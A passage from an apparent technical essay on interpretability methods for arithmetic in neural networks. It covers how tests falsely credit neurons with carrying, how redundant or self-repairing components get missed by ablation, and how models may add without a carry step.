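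The disagreement is partly about which claim the swap should support. P can push the network towards a carry, but the network does not get its carries from this pair of neurons, because their combined output is always 0. The same distinction applies to A and B, except that no single neuron there has both the response and the effect.

The second kind of claim usually matters more for explaining how a network carries. To help test such a claim when a direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one, researchers can swap activations along each part separately. The parts are A and B in the first layer, and (½, ½) and (½, −½) in the second. None of these four swaps changes the output, so the original effects came only from combining the two parts. Swapping neuron C alone does change the output, because C both varies with the carry and affects the output. As the GPT-2 result shows, it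 also helps to compare the swap along a direction with a swap of the whole layer, although a whole-layer swap can fail for other reasons, such as moving several quantities that cancel.

These problems make false successes more likely, so they don't explain why DAS failed to find a carry in Llama. DAS had 16 directions to train and could have used a dormant one, but it still failed on the random pairs. More flexible methods may eventually do better, but a high score from them would need more checking. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive nonlinear method can locate almost any variable, including one the model does not contain.

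## How neurons get credit for work they do not do

Tests on single neurons, like swaps along trained directions, can succeed for the wrong reason. A neuron can respond strongly to carries, and even pass ablation and patching tests, without computing them. Crediting a component with a computation it does not perform is a false attribution. Some false attributions come from the design of the questions and others from chance, and a remedy for one kind often does not fix the other.

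### A step, a line and a wave

Let s be the sum of the two digits in the units column, which never receives a carry. Suppose a network has three neurons whose activations depend only on s:

| Neuron | Activation | s = 2 | s = 9 | s = 10 | s = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if s is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Line | s/18 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Wave | sin(2πs/10) | 0.95 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.95 |

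Only the step neuron computes the carry. The line neuron tracks the size of the sum. The wave neuron's activation repeats every ten, so it depends only on the last digit of the sum and is the same for sums of 2 and 12.

Here is how much each neuron's activation differs in four comparisons:

| Comparison | Step | Line | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with a carry, minus average without | 1 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
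| s minus s − 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 minus 9 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 11 minus 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

The top row shows the plain difference of means for random digits. The average sum is 12.67 with a carry and 6 without, so the line neuron has a difference of 6.67/18, or 0.37. The wave neuron has an even larger difference. Sums that carry fall more often between 11 and 14, where the wave is positive, than between 16 and 18, where it is negative. Sums that don't carry fall more often between 6 and 9, where it is negative, than between 1 and 4, where it is positive.

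A different score may not help. The line neuron has an AUROC of 1, the same as the step neuron, because every sum that carries is larger than every sum that doesn't. Its Fisher score is 2, above every threshold Baeumel and colleagues tried in their search for digit neurons. The wave neuron scores lower, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a Fisher score of 0.24.

Pairing s with s − 10 means comparing, for example, 7 + 5 with 1 + 1. Both sums end in the same digit, so the wave neuron no longer shows a difference. But the two sums are now always ten apart, so the line neuron's difference grows from 0.37 to 0.56. This control would therefore strengthen the evidence for the wrong neuron, even though a researcher might adopt it to be more careful.

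Comparing 10 with 9 almost removes the line neuron but brings back the wave neuron, because the last digit changes.

Comparing 11 with 10 is a placebo test. Both sums carry, so any difference must come from something other than the carry. The line and wave neurons each change by as much here as they did between 9 and 10, so that earlier change is not evidence that either one detects a carry. Subtracting this row from the one above it appears to correct for this, giving 1 for the step neuron and 0 for the other two.

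The subtraction works for this wave only because of where the wave crosses zero. If the wave neuron's activation were cos(2πs/10) instead, the two differences would be 0.19 and −0.19, and the subtraction would give 0.38. A neuron that is active only when the sum is exactly 10 would score 2, twice as much as the step neuron. Each control removes a different confound, so choosing the right one requires knowing which confounds are present.

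A safer method is to plot the full response curve, which is the neuron's average activation at each value of s from 0 to 18. The step neuron's curve is flat up to 9, jumps at 10 and is flat again. The line neuron's curve climbs steadily, and the wave neuron's goes up and down. The questions should cover all 19 sums about equally, because only 1% of random digit pairs sum to 0 and only 1% sum to 18. A grid with one cell for each of the 100 digit pairs is better still, because it also shows whether a neuron responds to only one of the two digits.

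*Arithmetic in the Wild* does something similar with its 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by averaging each neuron's activation over all questions with the same answer. The resulting curves repeat at regular intervals, which a single comparison of carry and no-carry questions could not have shown.

Researchers who run interventions still need the response curve. Suppose a neuron in a later layer is active only when the line neuron's activation exceeds 0.53, and the network adds a 1 whenever this later neuron is active. Setting the line neuron to zero would then remove every carry. Swapping in its activation from another question would change the carry in exactly the cases where swapping a step neuron's activation would. The network does use the line neuron to carry, but the later neuron determines whether there is a carry. This is an example of the difference Hu and colleagues describe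 between causal relevance and causal role.

### Neurons selected by chance

The line and wave neurons at least respond to the digits, but in a large network, some neurons will pass a test despite having nothing to do with addition. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If a test wrongly flags one unrelated neuron in a thousand, it will flag about 459 of them. If the model also has 100 real carry neurons and the test finds them all, the list will contain about 559 neurons, 82% of them false positives.

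One remedy is to select neurons with one set of questions and test them with another. If the second test has the same error rate, fewer than one of the 459 should pass both. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) did this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* when they searched for the neurons that Llama 3 models use for arithmetic. For each operation and way of writing the question, they ranked neurons on 100 questions and ran interventions on another 100.

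However, held-out questions only protect against chance results. If both sets of questions come from the same generator, they share confounds, and the line neuron will pass the second test too.

Another remedy is to make the test stricter as the number of neurons grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive among the 458,752 neurons below 5%, a neuron counts only if its p-value is below about 0.0000001. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies this correction when testing whether neurons contribute consistently more to truthful answers than to untruthful ones.

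A threshold this strict can exclude real carry neurons. With 100 carry questions and 100 others, a neuron's averages on the two sets would have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to pass, while a difference of 0.24 would be enough with 1,000 of each.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives on the list instead of the chance of having any. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/m. It then flags the k neurons with the smallest p-values. If it flags 1,000 neurons, we should expect no more than about 50 of them to be false positives. (The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and neurons in the same network often respond alike.)

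Neither correction would remove the line neuron. Its averages with and without a carry are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so it passes almost any threshold, and asking more questions only makes the difference more statistically significant. The difference is real, but it reflects the size of the sum rather than the carry itself.

### What an untrained network would show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with a version of the language model BERT with random weights. An uncorrected search of the model's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews found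 patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive.

A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. The harder problem is that a probe on the random network could also predict the sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its activity still depended on the words in the sentence, and those words contain information about the sentiment.

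The same would happen with carries. Suppose each neuron in an untrained network has a random response to each digit of each number and adds the two responses. Larger digits make a carry more likely, so most of these neurons will correlate somewhat with the carry. For random digits, the typical correlation is about 0.19, positive or negative. With 2,000 questions, roughly half of the neurons would pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

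*The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends running the whole analysis on networks in which the mechanism cannot exist, such as copies with random weights. If B is the number of random networks and b is the number of them that score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

In the paper's test on sentiment, which used 100 random networks, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

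The test is hard to apply to each neuron separately. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for Llama would take about nine million networks. The test is better suited to a result that describes the whole search, such as the number of neurons flagged or the accuracy of a probe on the selected neurons.

Random sets of equal size take less work to compare against, because they come from the trained network itself. Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 nodes on their map of a five-digit addition model and disrupted the other 104. The model kept 94% of its accuracy when they replaced the disrupted nodes with averages, and 62% when they used values from other questions. When they kept 48 random nodes instead, the model got nothing right with either replacement.

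The contrast is large, but a random set is a weak baseline for this kind of test. If addition needs ten particular nodes, a random 48 of the 152 will contain all ten only about once in 200,000 tries. The result shows only that the search selected nodes far better than chance.

When researchers instead remove the selected set, the random set is a harder baseline to beat, because removing it does damage if it includes even a few important components. Naganna and colleagues found that removing the neurons shared by all three of their question formats quickly destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

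### A good probe with a bad ranking

Another common check is to train a probe on only the highest-ranked neurons. The ranking looks good if the probe can distinguish carry questions from others, but the probe's accuracy depends on the probe itself as well as the ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of the model's representation of a word, not the hidden units of an MLP, but the problem is the same. They took two kinds of probe, each with its own way of ranking entries, and tested each probe on both rankings, the reversed rankings and a random one.

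In a little under half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own ranking. Anyone who had compared the two methods only with each probe using its own ranking would have credited the ranking with the probe's success.

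One of the two probes often did well by memorising which words have which attribute. To detect this, Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real attribute minus its accuracy on labels assigned to words at random. To run the same test for carries, one would give each of the 100 digit pairs a random label. A probe that learns these labels nearly as well as the carry is mostly recognising the digits, and it will work on almost any set of neurons that encodes them.

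A third ranking, by difference of means, does not involve a probe. Probes usually did slightly worse with this ranking, but in multilingual BERT it was the best at finding entries that the model uses. For Spanish gender, shifting its top 50 entries at layer 2 towards the other gender changed 49% of the model's predictions. In 37% of cases the model predicted the right word with the wrong gender.

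The remaining 12% were errors of other kinds, and Antverg and Belinkov conclude that this ranking also tends to select entries that the model uses for other attributes. Naming such an entry after gender alone is a subtler false attribution, because the entry does help with gender but also has other uses.

### Components with several jobs

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned against assuming that a neuron is responsible for one distinct part of a task. They argued that pictures of what excites a neuron encourage this assumption, and that researchers should state in advance what result would prove them wrong.

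The models of Quirke and colleagues that both add and subtract show how far the assumption can fail. To build some of them, the researchers copied the weights of a trained addition model into a larger network and then trained it on both operations. In one such model, 48 of the nodes in use came from the addition model. These are the shares of the 48 that the model used for each kind of question afterwards:

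| Kind of question | Nodes used | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 88% |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 | 83% |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 | 60% |

The numbers add up to 111, so the average node is used for more than two kinds of question, and at least 34 of the 48 must be used for both addition and subtraction with a positive answer. Nodes that handled carries typically learned to handle borrowing too. In a six-digit model, one attention head has three labels at a single token: carrying from the ten-thousands column in addition, borrowing from the same column in subtraction, and reading the plus or minus sign.

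A node in these figures can be a whole MLP layer, which could serve both operations with separate groups of neurons, so the figures do not show that individual neurons contribute to both. Quirke and colleagues also found the sharing in models that they trained on both operations from the start, so copied weights are not its only cause.

A researcher who tested the six-digit model only on addition would call that head a carry head. The label would be correct for every question in the test set but wrong as a general description. The researcher might also predict, probably wrongly, that removing the head would leave subtraction intact.

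A head that the search labels with several jobs may also be doing one more general job. Addition and both kinds of subtraction all begin with the same two digits. A head that only brings these digits together would be necessary for all three, so the search would give it three labels even though it computes neither a carry nor a borrow.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses both for ordinary addition and to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. Someone who had tested only questions about months could easily have called these "month neurons", even though they do the same general job in all of these tasks.

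To show that the model computes an ordinary sum, the researchers took the part of the residual stream that represents the answer to a question about months and inserted it into an addition question. In over 60% of cases, the model answered with the predicted sum, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Testing a component on a related task can show that its label is too narrow, which more questions of the original kind could not do.

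### Labels that change with the questions

Even on a single task, a label can depend on which questions a researcher happens to use. The wave neuron from the start of this section makes a dramatic example. Suppose that one researcher uses only column sums from 5 to 14, and another uses only the extremes, from 0 to 4 and from 15 to 18:

| Column sums in the test | Wave neuron's average with a carry | Without | Difference |
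|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| 5 to 14 | 0.57 | −0.65 | 1.23 |
| 0 to 4 and 15 to 18 | −0.46 | 0.72 | −1.18 |

On sums from 5 to 14, the wave neuron has a larger difference than a real carry neuron. On the extremes, it looks like a neuron that signals the absence of a carry. Each researcher could repeat their test on any number of new questions of the same kind and get the same result.

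In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found real cases of this in a language model. They looked at the sentences that produced the highest values in individual entries of BERT's final representation. (They too call these entries neurons.) For entry 221, the top sentences among questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

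Across four collections of text, the entries examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both people judging a group of top sentences saw a pattern in 80% of the groups for entries and 82% of those for random directions, which mix all the entries together. It was therefore as easy to find a meaning for a random direction as for an entry. Both people also saw a pattern in 14% of groups of random sentences, so they may have imagined some of the patterns.

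Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to lie near each other and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic.

They did find some directions with a stable meaning. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the entry-word pairs they checked showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the entry's value increased. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most patterns that looked general in one collection did not hold in the others.

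Results still depend on the inputs when the model is newer than BERT and the method is less crude than looking only at the top sentences. *Calibrated concept profiles* measures how strongly each neuron in a code model responds to elements of Python such as loops. When the prompts were drawn again from the same mixture, the results were almost identical. Changing the mixture, for example the code surrounding the element, moved the results by a median of 2.3 times as much as redrawing did. Error bars based only on repeated draws would not include this variation.

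In Python, the word "for" can begin a loop or form part of a shorter expression that builds a list. The same work found that the sets of neurons that respond most to these two uses share only about a quarter of their members, so "neurons for the word 'for'" would be a poor label for either set. Two sets for the same use, from separate draws, share 87%, and random sets would share 5%.

To check labels across different ways of writing the same arithmetic question, Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sums in symbols, word problems and Python code, and found neurons that mattered in all three. They then labelled each neuron by the kind of number it responds to, such as answers in a certain range or with a certain remainder. The labels come from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), where one neuron can have several.

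For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four arithmetic operations was 30.6%. Naganna and colleagues emphasise the agreement with some reason, since most of a neuron's labels usually carried over and the overlap was far greater than chance. But almost half of the shared addition neurons changed at least one label when the questions used the same kind of numbers with different words around them.

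Part of this may come from the cut-off for assigning a label. A neuron receives a label when its activity matches a pattern with a score of at least 0.6, so a change from 0.61 to 0.59 would count as a disagreement even if the neuron responded almost identically in both formats. Comparing the full response curves in the three formats would show which neurons really changed.

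## How neurons that matter get missed

Stricter tests reduce false attributions, but they are also more likely to miss components that take part in the computation. Redundancy is the most awkward cause of such misses. When several components do the same job, removing any one of them changes little.

### Two heads, one carry

Suppose two attention heads both read the units digits. Each writes 1 to the residual stream if the digits produce a carry and 0 if they don't. A later neuron adds 1 to the tens digit whenever the two outputs sum to more than 0.5.

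| Intervention | Total on 234 + 518 | Answer | Total on 234 + 512 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 752 | 0 | 746 |
| Remove head A | 1 | 752 | 0 | 746 |
| Remove head B | 1 | 752 | 0 | 746 |
| Remove both | 0 | 742 | 0 | 746 |

Removing both heads makes the network fail every question that involves a carry, but a study that removes one component at a time gives each head a score of zero, because the other head still supplies the carry. Better test questions can't fix this, since questions without a carry don't need either head.

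Patching finds the heads only when we copy activations from 234 + 518 into 234 + 512. Copying head A's activation in this direction raises the total to 1 and changes the answer from 746 to 756. If we copy it in the other direction, the total falls to 1 but the answer stays at 752, so patching misses the head.

Chen, Yang and colleagues call this arrangement an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). With a threshold of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the same two heads would form an AND gate. Removing either head would then lose the carry, and inserting a carry through only one would have no effect. In a third arrangement, the adder, each component contributes its own share, and both kinds of test detect that contribution.

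Chen and colleagues therefore run both the insertion test and the removal test on every connection between components. They classify a connection as OR if only insertion finds it, AND if only removal does, and adder if both do. In GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between two names, the OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function. But the classification depends on the cut-offs. If the insertion test is more lenient than the removal test, some adder connections will look like OR gates, so Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that gave both tests about the same number of connections.

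### A map with heads missing

Quirke and colleagues ran into this problem with their own maps. Their automated search labels a node only if removing it makes an answer digit wrong, so neither head in the example above could get a label. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they reported that their ablation predictions matched perfectly. But that agreement covers only the nodes on the map, so it can't show that others are missing. In the 2026 version, they demonstrate that a map built from ablations can fail.

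They exposed the failure with a keep-only test, which disables every node that isn't on the map. The map for five-digit addition did fairly well, but the subtraction map for a six-digit model that adds and subtracts did not:

| Nodes left working | Accuracy kept on one kind of subtraction | On the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped nodes | About 50% | About 37% |
| Mapped nodes and about ten more heads | At least 94% | At least 94% |

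When Quirke and colleagues restored heads at random, they needed about 80 to repair subtraction. The missing part was therefore small and specific.

The search may have missed it because each last-layer head supplies too little of the signal to change the digit by itself. In patching tests, swapping these heads as a group reliably changed the borrow, but swapping a single head did almost nothing. If those swaps included questions that began without a borrow, the heads do not form a strict OR gate, because in an OR gate, inserting a borrow through one head would have been enough.

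Redundancy may also partly explain why the addition map kept only 62% of the accuracy with replacement values from other questions, but 94% with averages. Suppose a map contains head A but not head B, and the keep-only test replaces B's activation on 234 + 512 with its value from a question with a carry. The total becomes 1, and the network wrongly carries a 1. Replacing B with its average of 0.45 would leave the total below the threshold. Using values from other questions can therefore reveal a redundant head that averages would miss, although it can also cause errors by disturbing the network in other ways.

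These results come from a single training seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Other seeds could distribute the computation differently. An earlier version of the work lists 28 necessary attention-head nodes for one six-digit addition model and 35 for another that differed only in its seed. Both models needed 17 MLP nodes.

The number of necessary attention-head nodes also fell with longer training, from 30 in a five-digit model trained for 15,000 steps to 22 in one trained from the same seed for 40,000 steps. The second model may use fewer heads, or some of its heads may have acquired a substitute. Removing one node at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

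### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long known about this weakness in tests that remove one cause at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces it to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In the theory's simple form, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause, and ablation applies the same test to a network.

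In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if either rock alone had been removed, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. The breaking is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause.

If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have, the case is one of preemption. The analogue in a network is a component that contributes only after another fails. Researchers can find such backups by removing the components they already know about and testing again. This is harder with overdetermined effects, because they may find nothing to remove in the first round of tests.

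It is unclear how common strict overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported are some evidence that it occurs, but they come from a small model and depend on matching the two cut-offs.

Components whose effects add up can still look redundant if researchers count only wrong answers. Suppose the correct digit leads the runner-up by 5 points, and two heads each add 3 points to that lead. Removing either head cuts the lead to 2 points without changing the answer, but removing both puts the correct digit 1 point behind. Measuring the change in the lead reveals each head's effect, and is an easy way to find many components that otherwise look redundant.

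More varied questions can also help when two components overlap only partly. Suppose one neuron signals a carry whenever the units digits sum to at least 10, and another does so whenever both digits are at least 5. Either neuron is enough for 7 + 8, but only the first is active on 9 + 3. Of the 45 digit pairs that carry, 25 have both digits at 5 or above. On a test set drawn only from those 25, removing either neuron alone would change no answers, so both would be missed. Testing all 45 pairs would reveal the first neuron, because removing it breaks the other 20, but the second would still be missed.

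Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the components a search misses are not random, and its results will consistently underrepresent the more redundantly encoded information. This is an objection to researchers who may be willing to miss a few components because there are so many to search.

### Compensation after an ablation

*The Hydra Effect* (Google DeepMind, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of backup behaviour. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let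 later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that directly added 2 points would therefore appear to add only 0.6.

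Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Only one of the two responses means that there is a second source of the carry to find. Suppose a head adds 3 points in favour of a carry, but removing it lowers the total by only 1 point. A backup might have gone from contributing 0 to contributing 2, in which case the network has a second way to deliver the carry. Or a later component might have been subtracting 2 points in reaction to the head and stopped when the head was removed, in which case there is no second source.

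*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, which are later components that already oppose the main ones in the intact network. On the task of choosing between names, all seven of the later heads that fitted its account were counterweights. Recording each later component's contribution before and after the ablation can distinguish a counterweight from a backup.

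Backup and opposition can occur in the same network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the language model Pythia-410M. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, the backup response grew and the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct signal from the removed heads to the selected backup heads did not trigger the backup response. The backup heads therefore seem to react to wider changes in the network, and a test that follows a single connection could miss them.

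Something similar appears to happen between neighbouring layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it.

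In Llama 3.1 8B, these reversals were especially common at numbers and punctuation, which make up most of an arithmetic question. Ablations on such questions may therefore understate a layer's contribution more than ablations on ordinary prose would. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the replacement may be unrelated to the reversals.

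### Effects too small to pass the cut-off

A component can also go undetected without any substitute if it is needed only for rare questions. Suppose a researcher flags every component whose removal lowers accuracy on random questions by at least one percentage point. Three components are each essential when a carry passes through a particular set of sum-nine columns, and are otherwise unused:

| Sum-nine columns the carry passes through | Accuracy lost on random questions | Flagged? | Accuracy lost on those cascades alone |
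|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | Yes | 100 points |
| 2 | 0.45 points | No | 100 points |
| 3 | 0.045 points | No | 100 points |

The cut-off excludes the second and third components, although the network can't answer the corresponding questions without them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.04 points would include all three components, but also many others with small, general effects. Setting a separate cut-off for each input class avoids this trade-off.

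The head in a five-digit model that calculates a carry from the tens digits is a partial example. It uses an earlier position's value only to correct that carry. The correction matters when the tens digits sum to nine and the units digits produce a carry, which happens in 4.5% of random questions, so blocking the earlier value should leave the hundreds digit correct in the other 95.5%.

When a neuron matters only rarely and later layers compensate for its removal, the two reductions in its measured effect multiply. Suppose a neuron adds 4 points to the correct digit's score, but only on the 4.5% of questions where a carry passes through one particular column, and later layers restore 70% of the loss when it is removed. Its average measured effect is 0.045 × 4 × 0.3, or about 0.05 points. A neuron that adds an unimportant 0.1 points to every answer would rank above it.

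Testing cascades separately would raise the first neuron's score to 1.2 points. It would not help find the two redundant heads, whose scores are zero in every class.

### The cost of finding what is missing

The most direct remedy for redundancy is to remove components in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly. For a model with 152 nodes, it is:

| Size of group | Number of groups |
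|---|---|
| 1 | 152 |
| 2 | 11,476 |
| 3 | 573,800 |
| 10 | About 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Testing every pair is practical in a model this small, but not in a large one. The 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B form about 105 billion pairs.

Repeatedly halving the set of candidate components doesn't solve the problem. If head A is in one half and head B in the other, removing either half leaves the carry intact. A greedy search, which removes components one at a time and leaves out those that seem unnecessary, does better. It discards whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, because removing both would break the carry. But it still reports only one of the two heads.

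Researchers can reduce the number of groups to test by using what they know about the network, for example by removing all the heads that read the same column together. They then have to interpret any damage carefully, because removing many heads at once disturbs the network more and doesn't show which of those heads matter.

A keep-only test takes much less compute, because it needs only one intervention for the whole map. It detected the missing subtraction heads, but it can still pass an incomplete map. In the two-head example, a map that contains only head A passes if the test sets head B to zero, since one head is enough. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When they searched with both removal and insertion, the maps they found reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary maps with the same number of connections, but removing the maps found this way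 from the network did more damage.

It therefore makes sense to also run the opposite test, removing only the nodes on the map. If the map contains only head A, the carry survives, which shows that another source exists. If the carry disappears, the result is less clear, because removing so many nodes might have broken something that head B needs.

When a keep-only test fails, restoring nodes can show which ones are missing. If the map leaves out 104 nodes, one could restore each in turn, keep the one that helps most, and repeat. Finding ten nodes this way takes 104 + 103 + … + 95 = 995 tests, far fewer than testing every group of ten. This works well for OR gates, because restoring either head brings the carry back, but it can fail for AND gates, where restoring one node has no effect until the other is present.

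Backups require a different procedure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main heads, then measures how much more important each remaining head becomes. The paper tests this on GPT-2 Small's task of choosing between names, for which earlier work had documented three main heads and eight backups among the model's 144 heads. Ranking the other 141 heads by ordinary ablation separated the backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.60, while ranking them by their increase in importance raised it to 0.94. Researchers need to have found the main heads already, so the method is better suited to preemption than to overdetermination.

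Restoring a head in a damaged network shows that the head can do the job, but it may contribute nothing while the network is intact. Quirke and colleagues have better evidence for the last-layer heads they patched as a group, because patching them changed the borrow while the rest of the network was still working.

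## When the network uses a different algorithm

Anyone who searches for carry neurons assumes that the network has a carry step. Column-by-column addition needs this step, but numbers can be added in other ways without it. Three accounts of how language models add include no carry step, yet a test that uses carry questions would still return a list of neurons for a network that worked in any of these ways.

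### A difference that has to exist

Suppose a network gets both 234 + 512 = 746 and 234 + 518 = 752 right. If all its activations from some layer onwards were the same on both questions, its answers would be the same too, so some component must behave differently. This is true whatever algorithm the network uses to add, so finding such a component isn't evidence that the network computes a carry.

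The argument applies only where the answers differ. Both 27 + 58 and 31 + 54 equal 85. Only the first has a carry, but a network could process the two sums the same way from some layer onwards.

Interventions do not automatically solve the problem. A network could memorise all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, with one neuron for each question. Of these neurons, 4,500 would be active only when the units column carries. Removing them would break every question with a carry from the units and no others, and removing the remaining 5,500 would do the reverse. This would be a perfect double dissociation, even though the network has no carry step. Only the type of error would reveal this, because a network that had lost its neuron for 27 + 58 would have no particular reason to answer 75, the result of leaving out the carry.

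Showing that a probe can read the carry doesn't establish that the network computes it. If a layer stores the size of each units digit, a linear probe can add the two sizes and compare the total with 10, even if the network never does.

Dalton found a gap of this kind in Olmo-3-7B, where carries were easier to read than to control. Probes recovered carries about equally well before and after the later stages of post-training. Dalton then tried to change the carry in questions where this should alter only one digit of the answer. Swaps along learned directions gave the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the earlier version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Directly patching the eight tokens before the model calculated the relevant column never gave the complete predicted answer. The carry may be somewhere Dalton didn't look, or in a form that these swaps can't isolate.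 But Dalton also questions whether the addition circuits others have found in language models are faithful, since none has been shown to change a digit and update the resulting carry correctly.

These models wrote out their working before answering, so they could also keep a carry in the text. When Dalton stopped the final version from attending to a statement that used a carry, its answers changed little more than they did after blocking a random statement. Blocking the preceding statement as well, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair of statements. But it also disrupted other digits, so the lost carry can't explain all of the damage.

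### Many neurons with simple patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. On 27 + 58, for example, one neuron might slightly raise the scores of answers from 80 to 89, another the scores of odd answers, and a third the scores of answers ending in 5. Only 85 is raised by all three.

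The researchers patched Llama-3-8B's neurons one at a time at the last token and ranked them by their effect on the answer. For each operation, they kept the top 200 in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 in total. With the other neurons in those layers set to their averages, the model still did most of its arithmetic.

To match a neuron to a pattern, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers. For patterns in the answer, they also used the neuron's output weights to calculate how much it raised the correct answer's score on each question. They then compared the questions with the highest values to the questions that fit the pattern, and labeled the neuron with that pattern if the overlap was above 0.6.

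This procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the neurons. The figure depends partly on the list of patterns, which the researchers drew up after looking at the neurons, so their ablations are better evidence. For each pattern, they set all of its neurons to zero and tested 100 questions that fitted the pattern and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting questions fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less. A larger fall would be surprising if several patterns support each answer.

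They therefore also chose neurons separately for each question, removing those whose patterns matched it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

A carry test would give misleading results on some networks that don't use carrying neurons. Suppose a network has ten neurons, one for each last digit of the answer, and removing a neuron makes the network fail every question whose answer ends in that digit. None of these neurons is involved in carrying. But an answer ends in 0 when the units digits sum to 0, which happens for one of the hundred possible pairs, or to 10, which happens for nine. The neuron for 0 is therefore active on 20% of questions with a carry from the units and only 1.8% of those without. The neuron for 9 is never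 active on a question with a carry from the units.

On average, the neurons for 0 to 4 are more active on questions with a carry, and those for 5 to 9 on questions without. Removing each group would have these effects:

| Neurons removed | Carry questions that fail | Other questions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits 0 to 4 | 78% | 27% |
| Last digits 5 to 9 | 22% | 73% |

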